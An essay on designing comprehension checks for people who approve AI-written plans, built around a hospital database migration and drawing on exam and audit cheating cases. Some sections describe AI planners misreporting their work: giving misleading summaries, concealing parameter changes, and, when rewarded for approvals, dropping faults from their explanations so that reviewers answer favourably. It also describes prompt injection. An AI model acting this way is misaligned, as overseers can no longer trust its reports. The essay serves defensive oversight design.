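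Challen and Zilles reproduced the fault with a simulated student that knew all the material but volunteered none of it. The student received the highest grade, though it deserved the second-highest at best. The part of the system that held the answers had included some of their wording in its instructions to the part that asked the questions. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the grades given during the conversation only to steer it, and to base the final grade on a second reading of the transcript. Human questioners might want to do the same, since they can also forget which points came from their own questions.

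Simulated students also tried to extract answers, invent facts and manipulate the grading, and the system gave them all failing grades. But nobody tested either system on people who had rehearsed. At $0.27 a conversation, a reviewer with access to the hospital's AI examiner could rehearse twenty times for less than six dollars. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that anyone who practises until they can answer arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material, which is right as long as the questions really are arbitrary.

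For the first group, the researchers told an AI examiner to pick one of eight cases at random, but it chose the same one, about the property company Zillow, in six of seven exams. With a fair draw, any case would come up that often in only about one of every 5,000 sets of seven exams. After the researchers removed the Zillow case, the examiner chose one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams. For the second group, they used ordinary software to draw the cases, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

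An AI that questions reviewers about an AI-written plan may also mark them down for noticing what the planner missed, if it takes the right answers from the planner's summary. An engineer should therefore write the reference answers for any question that matters.

### Scoring fairly and asking fairly

Human questioners also have favourite questions, and reviewers will compare notes about them. If a questioner always follows up on the fallback, reviewers can prepare for that too. The hospital can draw the part of the plan for the opening question by lot and change the questioners regularly, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend for auditors.

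Questioners also differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite a British clinical exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one result in 25 from pass to fail or the reverse. When the two graded ten transcripts separately, they gave the same grade to only six, even though one of them had written the grading rules. They disagreed partly because one averaged the grades for different topics while the other used the lowest. Applying the same rule halved their disagreement.

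Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. The auditors rate five areas, so if they agreed on each area 90% of the time and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time.

Reading every question from a script would make the results more consistent but also make the exam predictable. A reasonable compromise is to give all reviewers of a plan the same opening question and changed condition, and let only the follow-ups vary. This would also answer some of the fairness complaints from students in New York, who objected that adaptive questions made the exam harder for some than for others. If reviewers take the check on different days, those questioned later need variants of the fixed questions.

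A fluent speaker can seem to understand more than a hesitant one. One international student in New York said the difficulty was sometimes in putting thoughts into English under pressure, not in knowing the material. Exam length was also a poor guide to understanding. In the first group, the shortest exam lasted nine minutes and earned the highest score, 19 out of 20, while the longest lasted 41 minutes and earned 12. Letting reviewers draw a timeline and point to it helps. A second scorer who reads a transcript won't hear an accent or a confident tone, but will still see hesitation.

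Oral questioning can also fail people who are merely nervous. In New York, 83% of the first group's survey respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one, compared with 63% in the second. Several things changed between the two groups, so the drop has no single clear cause, and the figures may not apply to human questioners. But some of the exam's problems would bother anyone. In the first group, 31% of the examiner's question turns contained more than one question, and the examiner treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call. When students asked it to repeat a question, it often reworded the question in a way that changed the meaning.

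A human questioner can avoid all three by asking one thing at a time, repeating a question word for word, and waiting half a minute before speaking again. Reviewers who can't show what they know out loud should be able to answer follow-up questions in writing.

Questioning a few people in person takes little more time than a written check. Suppose the hospital spends two hours writing opening questions, two questioners each read the plan for an hour, and both spend half an hour on each reviewer, including scoring. Questioning three reviewers then takes seven hours, compared with six and a half for the written check estimated earlier. With twenty reviewers, questioning takes 24 hours and the written check takes 15.

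For a plan as risky as the migration, the hospital should question every reviewer. For routine plans, it can give everyone a written check and question one reviewer in four, chosen at random, before the approvals count. A reviewer who relies on rehearsed answers for eight such checks has a 90% chance of being questioned at least once.

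## Preventing AI systems from supplying the answers

A reviewer can pass many checks with no preparation by giving an AI assistant the plan and the questions, then copying its answers. If the assistant gets each question right 80% of the time, a reviewer who never opens the plan has an 88% chance of passing the ten-question check described earlier, which requires at least seven correct answers.

AI systems can also undermine a check when no reviewer cheats, in ways that banning assistants does not prevent. A planner that writes the quiz on its own plan chooses what the quiz leaves out. If the planner is rewarded for approvals, its explanations may come to fit the questions that reviewers expect.

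### Reviewers who have an assistant answer

In February 2026, the accounting firm KPMG Australia disclosed 28 cases of staff using AI improperly in internal tests since July 2025. One case involved a partner who is also a registered company auditor. According to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the partner was taking a mandatory course on AI, which recommended downloading a reference manual. Staff may consult such material during KPMG's open-book tests but may not upload it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded the manual and had the tool answer an exam question. KPMG's internal monitoring detected this in August 2025.

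KPMG fined the partner more than A$10,000 in future income and required a retake, as The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) also reports. The partner self-reported to the professional body for chartered accountants, which opened its own investigation. The other 27 cases involved staff at manager level or below, according to International Accounting Bulletin. KPMG promised to disclose such cases with its annual results. KPMG Australia's August 24 results announcement (2026) does not include the number of cases, though the firm may have published it elsewhere.

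The firm runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year, so 28 cases in seven and a half months is about one in every 450 tests. The true rate is probably higher. Andrew Yates, then the chief executive, said KPMG found cases as soon as it began monitoring in 2024, after earlier answer-sharing scandals. The firm has since started blocking access to AI during tests, but software on its computers can't detect a reviewer photographing the screen with a private phone.

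Other organizations have lost confidence in remote tests. In December 2025, the UK's largest accounting body, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, announced that students would have to take exams in person. Its chief executive said AI had brought a "tipping point" and that cheating methods were advancing faster than safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined $7,000 for using AI to cheat*. The decision is good evidence that the association distrusted its own safeguards, but it doesn't show how much cheating they missed.

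Supervised exams aren't safe either. In November 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's national tax accountant exam confessed to using AI. He photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone, according to Khaleej Times' *Top scorer on South Korean national tax exam confesses to cheating* (2026). The time limit of about a minute per question didn't prevent this. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea puts a lens on AI glasses cheating claims in tax exam* reported that, before the confession, the exam authority was still asking test centers and proctors whether they had noticed anything.

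One candidate who used AI to cheat in South Korea's tax accountant exam got scores so high that they gave him away. The Straits Times' *Top scorer in South Korea’s tax accountant exam admits to AI-assisted cheating* reports that he answered 159 of 160 multiple-choice questions correctly in the first round, with a perfect score in a tax law paper on which candidates averaged about 30 out of 100. A high score on a comprehension check wouldn't reveal cheating in the same way, because most reviewers who understand the plan should do well. If they each answer five questions with a 90% chance of getting each one right, 59% of them will get a perfect score. A reviewer who cheats can also get one question wrong on purpose.

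Statistics on the whole group help only slightly more. Hyeon, in *Number of high scorers on tax exam surges 33 times*, reports that 66 candidates scored at least 90 in introductory accounting, compared with two the year before. Widespread cheating could explain this, but so could an easier exam. An easier exam should also have raised average candidates' scores, so the exam authority could compare the rest of the scores with the previous year's.

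Detection tools can also lead to false accusations. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of honest tests would flag about 125 over seven and a half months at KPMG, more than four times the number of cases the firm identified. At a hospital where 20 reviewers each take a monthly check, it would wrongly flag two or three checks a year. A record that someone uploaded a file is much stronger evidence than software classifying an answer as AI-written. Such software can't assess multiple-choice answers, because they contain no text to analyze.

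### Quizzes that the planner writes

Litt has his agent quiz him on its code changes. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it keeps the work from getting ahead of his understanding. Alderson, another developer, has an agent ask five questions of increasing difficulty about a whole codebase. He finds it most useful to discuss the questions he got wrong.

This is a sensible way to learn, because a wrong answer shows the programmer what to look at next. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a trial by Anthropic in which comprehension held up among participants who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations instead of delegating everything. These participants may have been more curious or capable from the start, but the finding fits what Litt and Alderson describe.

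Other programmers base approval on the quiz. The blogger Guo writes that if he can't answer the agent's questions confidently, he probably shouldn't approve the change. PR Quiz, which dkamm announced in *Show HN*, blocks a code change until somebody passes an AI-written quiz on it. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a similar tool in which Anthropic's model Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, and the developer who wrote the change must get all three right.

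The IslandBytes tool has weaknesses that any organization copying it should avoid. Authors can retry as often as they like. If each of the three questions has four options, there are 64 combinations to try, and four attempts are enough if the tool shows which answers were wrong. The answer key sits in a hidden part of the web page, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. IslandBytes says that bots can't pass because the tool checks whose account is answering, but the account's owner can paste in answers from a chatbot.

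These flaws are easy to fix. PR Quiz already lets organizations limit attempts, and a user of Litt's instructions has posted a version that shuffles the options and evens out their length. The planner's choice of questions is much harder to fix.

Suppose the planner at the hospital tests reviewers on when the switch takes place, how long both databases receive prescriptions, and how long the old one stays available. A reviewer can answer all three questions correctly from the plan without realizing that going back to the old database would lose Monday's prescriptions. The check therefore doesn't distinguish reviewers who understand this problem from those who don't. The planner would probably have changed the plan if it had found the problem, so the faults that remain are mostly ones its questions are unlikely to cover.

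In the instructions that geoffreylitt published, an agent explains a change and ends the explanation with a quiz. The revised version tells the agent to avoid trivia "that cannot be inferred from the page". That is fair to a learner, but a reviewer can pass by knowing only the agent's account of the change, and the quiz leaves out anything missing from that account.

Litt wants to understand the code so that he can contribute the next idea. He doesn't claim that his quiz proves a change is safe, and he thinks agents are getting better at checking their own work. He also still reads the code after the explanation. But a reviewer who is supposed to stop bad plans needs questions from someone else.

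### A pilot with high school students

One study directly compares questions from the agent with other ways of asking for approval. Sabri, in *Stop Pressing 1*, presented the design at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. Students in high school computer science classes repeatedly decide whether to approve an AI agent's actions under one of three conditions:

- They simply confirm the action.
- They make an independent prediction, presumably of what the action will do.
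- They answer verification questions that the agent has written.

Some of the actions contain seeded misbehavior. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each kind would look like at the hospital.

| Misbehavior in the pilot | At the hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden parameter change | The plan says 48 hours of overlap, but the script runs for 24 |
| Action substitution | A step labeled "copy" moves the records and deletes the originals |
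| Omitted side effect | The switch also turns off allergy warnings |
| Misleading summary | "All prescriptions remain recoverable for 30 days" |
| Dependency substitution | The script installs a different database driver from the one in the plan |

The pilot also examines whether a compromised agent can use its own questions to attack the check. An agent that has shortened the overlap could ask three reasonable questions about the switch. A student who answered them correctly might then approve with more confidence than one who had only pressed a button.

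Sabri counts how often participants flag clean requests as well as how often they catch the seeded bad ones. A student who flags 16 of 20 bad requests but also 12 of 20 good ones is mostly just suspicious, while one who flags 12 bad requests and one good one can tell good requests from bad.

The published abstract gives no results, and the poster isn't online. Even good results would apply only partly to engineers, because high school students approving actions in a classroom know less and have less at stake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for human approval gates in general as only "directional". It recommends injecting the failures that a gate is supposed to handle, as Sabri does.

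The hospital could also benefit from comparing predictions with what the agent does, as the pilot does. Reviewers would predict which prescriptions would remain after a failure on Wednesday. Engineers could then run the migration on a test copy, force that failure, and see which ones remain. The right answer would come from the databases instead of the planner's description of them.

### When approval is rewarded

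An AI planner can coach reviewers through its explanations even if it writes none of the check's questions. This can happen without any intent to deceive if someone selects for approval. A developer might train the planner on whether people approved its plans, or a hospital manager might keep adjusting its instructions until reviewers send back fewer plans.

Suppose 20 of every 100 plans have a serious fault, and the planner can explain its plans either reassuringly, by stressing safeguards, or candidly, by pointing out what could go wrong. Reviewers approve 95% of sound plans and 70% of faulty ones when the explanations are reassuring, compared with 90% and 30% when they are candid.

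| | Reassuring | Candid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound plans approved, of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Faulty plans approved, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total approved | 90 | 78 |

These invented numbers show how the reward works. If the planner earns one point per approval, the reassuring style scores 12 points more than the candid style, and eight of those points come from approved faulty plans. Deducting points for faults discovered later would help. If every fault is discovered, the candid style scores higher only when the deduction exceeds 1.5 points per approved faulty plan ($90-14c=78-6c$ gives $c=1.5$). If only half of the faults are discovered, the deduction has to exceed three points for each one discovered.

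A comprehension check can strengthen this effect when its questions are predictable. If every check asks how a step is undone, plans whose explanations contain a neat answer will be approved more often. For example, "Staff can return to the old database, which remains available for 30 days" is true and easy to repeat. A reviewer is more likely to object if the explanation adds "but every prescription since the switch will be missing". Over many rounds of selection, the planner's explanations could come to include the first statement and leave out the second, and reviewers' scores on the check would rise.

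The evidence for this is indirect. The small user study of trust described at the start didn't reward the planner for approval, so it suggests only that trust and judgment can diverge. It doesn't show how quickly they would diverge if the planner were rewarded, or whether a comprehension check would slow this down.

Explanations with references are easier to check. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI system that answers reviewers' questions with pointers to the places in the code that support each answer. A reviewer can follow the pointers to check a claim, but they don't lead to problems that the explanation leaves out. According to the paper, answering questions about functional defects requires understanding the whole change, while a few lines are often enough to answer questions about maintainability.

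To test whether explanations help, an organization could give some reviewers the plan with its explanation and others the plan alone, then compare how many seeded faults each group finds. If explanations raise scores on the usual questions but not the share of faults found, they are only preparing reviewers for the questions. But reliably distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 90 results per group, more than most hospitals could collect in a year.

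It is easier to remove the planner's reward for supplying the answers. The people who train or adjust the planner shouldn't measure its success by reviewers' approvals or check scores. If they want to reward its explanations at all, they can reward those that help reviewers find faults deliberately planted in the plan, with a deduction when reviewers flag faults that aren't there.

### What each safeguard costs

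**Independent questions** are the only safeguard here that addresses a planner's blind spots. An engineer needs about four hours to write four questions, by the earlier estimate, while IslandBytes puts the cost of its AI-written quiz at 5 to 10 cents. Using a different AI system to draft the questions is a reasonable compromise, though it may overlook the same things as the planner. The plan could also influence that system through prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads acts as an instruction to it. A comment below Litt's instructions warns of prompt injection. An engineer should therefore choose the final questions, and whoever drafts them should work from the plan without the planner's explanation.

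**Unaided answering** prevents an assistant from taking the check for the reviewer. Reviewers don't have to answer from memory, since they can keep the plan open on paper or on an offline laptop. The rule needs to say exactly what it forbids, because KPMG's staff were allowed to download a manual but not to upload it, and people can easily lose track of that distinction. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits likewise forbid AI-generated answers. Some reviewers rely on software to read text aloud or translate it, so a complete ban on software would fail people who understand the plan.

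Supervised sittings make the ban harder to evade. If three reviewers take the check together, half an hour of one supervisor's time adds about 8% to the six and a half hours estimated for a written check. Getting them into the same room may take more time, especially if one works nights and another works from home. South Korean employers now inspect glasses as well as watches, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea Inc. on high alert after AI cheating rocks national tax exam*, but one company source admitted that they still lack an effective solution. A hospital has an advantage over a national exam because the supervisor can ask each reviewer to explain one answer before leaving.

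**Allowing the usual tools** makes the check more like the job. A reviewer who will use an assistant to examine every real plan should perhaps show that they can use it well. A South Korean business professor made a similar proposal after the scandal, and the accounting firm PwC plans to train staff in this kind of work. *After Embracing AI, PwC Is Now Training 85,000 Workers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes one possible exercise, in which a tax professional examines an AI-generated analysis that looks convincing but may rest on incomplete information. The training is due to start in December 2026, so there are no results yet.

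When reviewers may use tools, the score measures the reviewer and the assistant together. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that the agent users in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend their web game without the agent. Before using a task that allows tools, the check's designer should therefore give it to the assistant alone. If the assistant passes, a reviewer's score on the task is little evidence of the reviewer's own understanding.

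A better task depends on something the assistant can't know. The hospital might give reviewers an AI-written analysis that says staff can lift the read-only setting within minutes of going back to the old database. A reviewer who knows that only two administrators have permission to do this, and that neither works on Wednesdays, should object.

The migration justifies the extra hours. An engineer should write the questions, and reviewers should answer them in a supervised room without AI before doing one task with their usual tools. Few organizations could do this for every plan. *Vibe Coding* describes how Amazon limited a 90-day "code safety reset", with two-person review and formal approval, to changes affecting about 335 critical systems. The hospital could reserve its strictest rules for plans that can harm patients or destroy records. For routine plans, reviewers can use the planner's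 quiz to prepare, as long as someone other than the planner writes at least one of the questions that count.

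## Removing the organization's reasons to coach its reviewers

A department waiting for an approval benefits when the reviewer passes the check, whether or not the reviewer understands the plan. A fail immediately and visibly delays the project. A false pass usually does no visible harm because most plans are sound, and any harm may appear months later in another department.

Whether the department teaches its reviewers or coaches them depends largely on which takes less staff time overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that teaching a hospital reviewer about the migration takes eight hours of staff time, coaching them takes one, and a fail adds 40. If 95% of taught reviewers pass, teaching takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 40 = 10 hours per reviewer. If the check is so predictable that coached reviewers pass just as often, coaching takes only three. But if only 40% of coached reviewers pass,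 coaching takes 25 hours, and even a manager who cares only about the pass will prefer teaching. On these figures, coaching takes less time than teaching whenever more than 77.5% of coached reviewers pass.

Better questions therefore weaken the motive to coach. They do less against an employer that can get passes in other ways:

- It can circulate the answers.
- It can lower the pass mark, perhaps after a run of fails that it blames on the questions.
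- It can let reviewers retake the check until they pass.
- It can train them only on what the check covers, such as the fallback, and skip the rest of the plan.
- It can send its plans to the reviewers who pass most easily.

Some of these don't require dishonesty. A manager who notices that one reviewer always clears plans by lunchtime may start sending that person every urgent plan without wondering why the others take longer.

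### Audit firms whose staff shared answers

The best-documented cases come from large accounting firms, which audit companies' financial statements. These firms test their own auditors after training courses, but also need those auditors available for work. At KPMG in the US, auditors had three attempts at each test. According to a 2019 order against the firm by the SEC, the US securities regulator, an auditor's performance manager got involved after a second fail. After a third, the auditor had to repeat the training and could not do audit work until they passed. Auditors also understood that failing could reduce their pay.

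KPMG employees who had passed a test emailed images of their answers to colleagues or gave them printouts. Some partners in charge of audits sent answers to their subordinates and asked for answers in return. Most of the sharing took place among junior staff, and nobody reported it to the firm's ethics hotline before the investigation began. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), some of the tests were part of training that an earlier order had required of KPMG because of audit failures.

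Some auditors lowered the pass mark themselves. Until November 2015, the link to each test contained a setting such as "MasteryScore=70", and the server accepted whatever number the auditor typed in place of the 70. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times, and some people passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

Ernst & Young (EY) had a similar flaw in its testing software, which let people pass with as few as one correct answer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) describes how the firm disciplined people who exploited the flaw, put warnings on its tests, and repeatedly told staff not to cheat. Staff still shared answer keys, including those for the ethics exam accountants take to get their license. Many told the firm's investigators they knew this broke the rules but did it because they had too much other work or had failed the test several times.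 Colleagues who kept quiet often said they hadn't thought of it as cheating or didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

Senior people at KPMG Netherlands had staff sit with them during tests. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reports in *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) that the firm's future head of assurance had a subordinate sit with him during a test in 2018, and had several others do so in 2020, when he held the post. The chairman of the supervisory board, which is supposed to hold management to account, had a staff member beside him for two tests in 2021. He left for a meeting during one of them, and the staff member finished it for him. The firm's monitoring at the time recorded only whether people had completed their tests.

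| Firm | Period | People involved | Senior people | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KPMG, US | To at least 2018 | No total given | Partners in charge of audits shared answers | $50 million, partly for using stolen inspection plans |
| EY, US | 2012–2015 and 2017–2021 | Over 200 used the software flaw; 49 shared ethics exam keys; hundreds cheated on courses | Senior lawyers and managers left a misleading statement to the SEC uncorrected | $100 million |
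| KPMG, Netherlands | 2017–2022 | Over 500 | Head of assurance and supervisory chairman had help | $25 million |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY, Netherlands | 2018–2022 | Hundreds at each firm | Partners at the firms shared answers | $3 million, $3 million and $2.5 million |

The figure of 500 comes from Ho's *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*. EY's penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the agency's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). The California Board of Accountancy then put the firm on probation for 24 months and added $1.8 million. By April 2024, the PCAOB had sanctioned nine firms in about three years for failing to control answer sharing (PCAOB, 2024). It sanctioned the last three firms in the table in June 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

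These cases show that answer sharing can spread through a large firm for years, but they don't show how common it is. The regulators didn't report what fraction of test takers shared answers, and some of those who did may have known the material. The tests also covered general training rather than a particular plan. A hospital probably cares more about its own prescriptions than an accounting firm does about an online course, so the temptation to share answers may be weaker there. Still, a department that needs an approval quickly is in much the same position as an audit partner who needs a team within days.

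### Preparing for the inspection instead of the audit

KPMG also prepared its staff for an outside examination. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits, and in its 2013 inspections it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. The firm hired one of the regulator's own inspectors, who brought the confidential list of audits due for inspection in 2015. Leaders had him explain to some partners why their audits had been on the list, which helped the partners shape their answers to the inspectors. In its training materials, the firm stressed giving the "best first answer", because its leaders believed that the way staff answered questions strongly affected whether inspectors found deficiencies.

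In March 2016, another contact at the regulator leaked the names of 13 clients. KPMG staff went back over the records of seven bank audits on the list while they could still edit them, checking how the auditors had tested the banks' allowance for bad loans. Inspectors had often criticized the firm on this subject. According to the SEC, that year's inspections produced no comments on the general allowance. Inspectors singled out two of the seven audits as successes they wanted to learn from. One of the partners involved worried that the firm would have trouble explaining a relapse if it couldn't get the list again.

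After the leak was discovered, the regulator inspected ten other banks instead of those on the list and found deficiencies in KPMG's audits of the allowance at six. The comparison is small, and the inspectors may have looked harder the second time. But KPMG's audits in general were evidently worse than the first results suggested.

A department that learns which of its reviewers will be questioned in person can get the same result with far less effort by coaching only them. If the hospital questions one reviewer in four, it should draw the name after the written check and tell nobody, including the department's managers, before the questioning.

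### When coaching works

Coaching doesn't always achieve much. SAT preparation is a large industry, but controlled comparisons suggest that the courses add little to scores. In 1999, Donald Powers and Donald Rock, of the company that makes the test, compared coached students with uncoached ones and adjusted for differences between the groups. They estimated that coaching added roughly 10 points in the verbal part and under 20 in mathematics, on scales from 200 to 800. The company had an interest in a low figure, but Derek Briggs, a university researcher, got similar results. The gains students report after a course are often much larger, partly because most people do somewhat better on a second attempt even without coaching.

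SAT coaches don't know which questions will come up, and the skills the test measures take years to build. But the people who shared answers at the audit firms knew the questions, KPMG's leaders knew which files inspectors would open, and the student pilots had seen most of their exam in print. Coaching is effective in such cases because it substitutes for the knowledge being tested. A comprehension check that reuses its questions is more like the pilots' exam than the SAT.

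When a check has a pass mark, even weak coaching matters more than its effect on the average score suggests. On the ten-question check with a pass mark of seven, a reviewer who doesn't understand the plan but has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly will pass 5.5% of the time. If coaching raises that chance to 45%, the average score rises by half a question, but false passes nearly double, to 10.2%.

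### Perfect scores at a missile base

Pressure from superiors can lead people to cheat even on tests they would pass honestly. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. Nearly a hundred officers came under suspicion. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated any score below 100% as a blemish and considered the scores when deciding promotions. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass.

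The Air Force's inquiry criticized leaders for focusing on perfection. Nine officers lost their command posts, and the Air Force switched the monthly tests to pass-fail grading.

Arithmetic helps explain the officers' behavior. On a twenty-question test, someone who has a 95% chance of getting each question right will score at least 90% in about 92% of attempts, but will get every question right in only 36%. That person has little reason to cheat if 90% is enough, but if the boss expects 100%, they will fall short nearly two times in three unless they get help.

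A hospital that ranks its departments by average score on the comprehension check would again give them a reason to coach their reviewers. Managers need to know only whether a reviewer has passed. The people who maintain the check need the scores to find faulty questions, but they don't decide promotions.

### Investors whom the broker wants to pass

Some financial regulators expect firms to screen ordinary investors before selling them risky products. A firm earns nothing from a customer who fails the screening, so it has a reason to make failing difficult.

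In August 2023 ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, sued the trading platform eToro over contracts for difference, which let customers bet on price movements, usually with borrowed money. The case concerns the screening test eToro used to decide which customers belonged to the product's target market. ASIC alleged that the test was very hard to fail because customers could change their answers as often as they liked and received a prompt when an answer might make them fail. It filed its *Amended Statement of claim* (2024) the following April. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v eToro Aus Capital Limited (No 2)* (2025), decided that August, the Federal Court of Australia dealt with eToro's late expert evidence and left its relevance to be decided at trial. No judgment on the merits appears to have followed by October 2026, so ASIC's claims are still allegations.

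In a similar Australian case, now concluded, the local derivatives arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance let customers repeat a multiple-choice test until they scored high enough to qualify as sophisticated investors. iTnews' *Australian court fines Binance unit $10 million* reports that this status took away protections that ordinary investors have. In about nine months, the company wrongly classified 524 people, more than 85% of its Australian customers, though not all of them through the test. They lost A$8.7 million and paid A$3.9 million in fees. The company admitted the failures, and the court imposed the A$10 million penalty on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Funds Update* (2026). The penalty and A$13.1 million in compensation cost the company nearly six times what it had collected in fees. But the penalty came almost three years after the misclassification ended, and a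 manager could also face no consequences for a false pass on a hospital plan until long afterwards.

For certain high-risk investments, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to change the questions when a customer retakes the test, and to make a customer who has failed twice wait at least 24 hours before another attempt. Changing the questions probably does more than the wait, since people can still remember the old questions a day later, but the wait may stop them from clicking through one attempt after another.

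### What retakes do to a pass mark

If a reviewer without the plan has a probability $p$ of passing one check, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A reviewer with a 5.5% chance of passing a single check has about a 25% chance ($1-0.945^5$) of passing at least once in five attempts. The test-wise reviewer, who has a 38% chance on a single check, has about a 76% chance in three attempts. The table compares them with a reviewer who understands the plan fairly well and gets each question right 80% of the time.

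| Attempts allowed | False pass, 40% right per question | False pass, 60% right per question | Reviewer with 80% right per question fails every attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 11% | 62% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 76% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 91% | Under 0.01% |

One retake is worth allowing because it lets through most of the reviewers who understood the plan but failed the first time. Further retakes help hardly any more of them, while more reviewers pass without understanding the plan. With five attempts, the check does almost nothing to stop a test-wise reviewer who doesn't understand it.

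Attempts are independent only if each one uses new questions. If the questions repeat, a reviewer can pass by elimination, as in the IslandBytes quiz. Seeing the right answers helps reviewers learn, so the hospital can go through them after a failed attempt, as long as the retake covers something else.

Any limit on retakes also creates a problem, because people about to run out of attempts have the strongest reason to cheat. Some EY staff said they had cheated because they kept failing. The hospital could therefore offer one written retake and then half an hour of questioning in person, which is harder to pass by luck. A reviewer who still fails would hand the plan to somebody else but would not be barred from their job.

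### Who writes, scores and assigns

The department that wants the approval shouldn't write the questions, set the pass mark, score the answers or choose the reviewers. Outside oversight does little good if the overseer lets the interested party do these things anyway. In October 2026, for example, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, fined Innovate Awarding, a company that issues vocational qualifications, £185,000. Innovate had broken its own rules by letting a training center claim certificates for the center's own learners. In one instance, 130 learners registered and received their certificates within 24 hours. Innovate has since revoked 847 of the 851 certificates issued to that center's learners, but took more than two years after the first concerns to finish.

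At the hospital, the patient safety office could run the check, provided nobody judges the office by how quickly projects move. A small hospital without such an office could swap scorers with another hospital, or at least have the check scored by someone whose work doesn't depend on the plan.

Plans should go to reviewers chosen at random from those who know enough about the subject, so that the department can't send everything to the person who always passes. The draw will sometimes pick someone who is busy, so the rule needs to specify who may excuse a reviewer. Otherwise, the department will find reasons to excuse the strict ones.

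The pass mark needs similar protection. The people who run the check should set it before anyone takes the check, and apply any change only to later plans. They should also recalculate each result from the stored answers. At KPMG, a pass with 25% correct would have stood out if anyone had compared the results with the answers. Matching wrong answers are a weaker sign of cheating. Suppose two reviewers get the same four questions wrong. If the three wrong options on each question were equally tempting, the reviewers would choose the same wrong option all four times in one of 81 such pairs by chance. But good wrong options reflect common misreadings, so two honest people may well make the same mistakes, and a match justifies only asking both reviewers a follow-up question, not accusing them.

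Training reviewers only on what is tested is the hardest of these methods to forbid, because it looks like ordinary training. The hospital can make it less useful by drawing questions from the whole plan and keeping the unpublished question templates away from the people who train the reviewers.

### What a fail should cost

At KPMG, a third fail kept auditors off their work and could affect their pay. The missile officers feared for their promotions. In both cases, the test-takers and the people around them wanted a good result by whatever means. If a reviewer who fails only has to spend some time studying, they have less reason to accept coaching. The people who run the check can keep the result between themselves and the reviewer, and tell the department only that the plan needs another reviewer.

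A reviewer who keeps failing the checks shouldn't go on approving such plans, and will probably see losing that role as a penalty whatever the hospital calls it. The loss will matter less to the reviewer if reviewing is a small part of the job and carries no bonus.

The project can't be protected in the same way. A fail has to delay it, because the check would be pointless if the plan went ahead anyway. But the hospital can make delays less frequent. Suppose a plan needs three reviewers, and each one who understands it has an 8% chance of a false fail, as in the five-question check with a pass mark of four. Even if all three understand the plan, at least one will fail 22% of the time. If the hospital prepares four reviewers and needs any three of them to pass, false fails delay only about 3.4% of plans.

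The spare reviewer also makes false passes more likely. If all the reviewers are test-wise and each has a 34% chance of passing, all three in a group of three will pass about 4% of the time, but at least three in a group of four will pass about 12% of the time. The hospital can avoid this by using the spare reviewer only when a reviewer has failed for an innocent reason, such as misreading a question, but it has to decide what counts as innocent. Scheduling the check a week before the deadline is simpler, because it leaves time for a retake and gives the manager less reason to hand out last month's questions on Thursday evening.

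Some plans can't wait for a reviewer to pass the check. If the old database is failing on a Saturday night, the hospital may have to move off it immediately. A senior manager should then be able to approve the plan in their own name, with a record that no one passed the check. This is better than a hurried false pass, because anyone who reads the record later will know that nobody had shown they understood the plan.

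### Punishing cheats without punishing fails

The obvious objection to the blame-free rule in Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit is that staff at accounting firms cheated despite plenty of warnings, so an organization that promises not to blame anyone will get even more cheating.

Warnings have a poor record at audit firms that gave their staff little reason to expect to be caught. In June 2019, the head of EY in the US wrote to all staff about KPMG's penalty and told them that sharing answers was highly unethical. Afterwards, 91 auditors still asked for, used or shared answer keys. At KPMG Netherlands, the overwhelming majority of those involved shared answers at least once after news of the same penalty. The SEC found that EY kept issuing warnings without adding any controls to detect cheating. These failures are therefore evidence against threats without detection, but only weak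 evidence against threats that people believe.

The more often the hospital detects coaching, the smaller the penalty needs to be. In the earlier example, coaching saved the department seven hours when coached reviewers passed as often as taught ones. To outweigh that gain, the penalty has to be worth more than 350 hours if the hospital detects one case in 50, or more than 35 hours if it detects one in five. Colleagues also find it easier to report coaching when the penalty is small and likely. The EY staff who wanted to keep their friends out of trouble might have spoken up if the penalty had been retaking the test. KPMG Australia's monitoring of AI use, which cost one partner more than A$10,000, is closer to this approach than EY's emails were.

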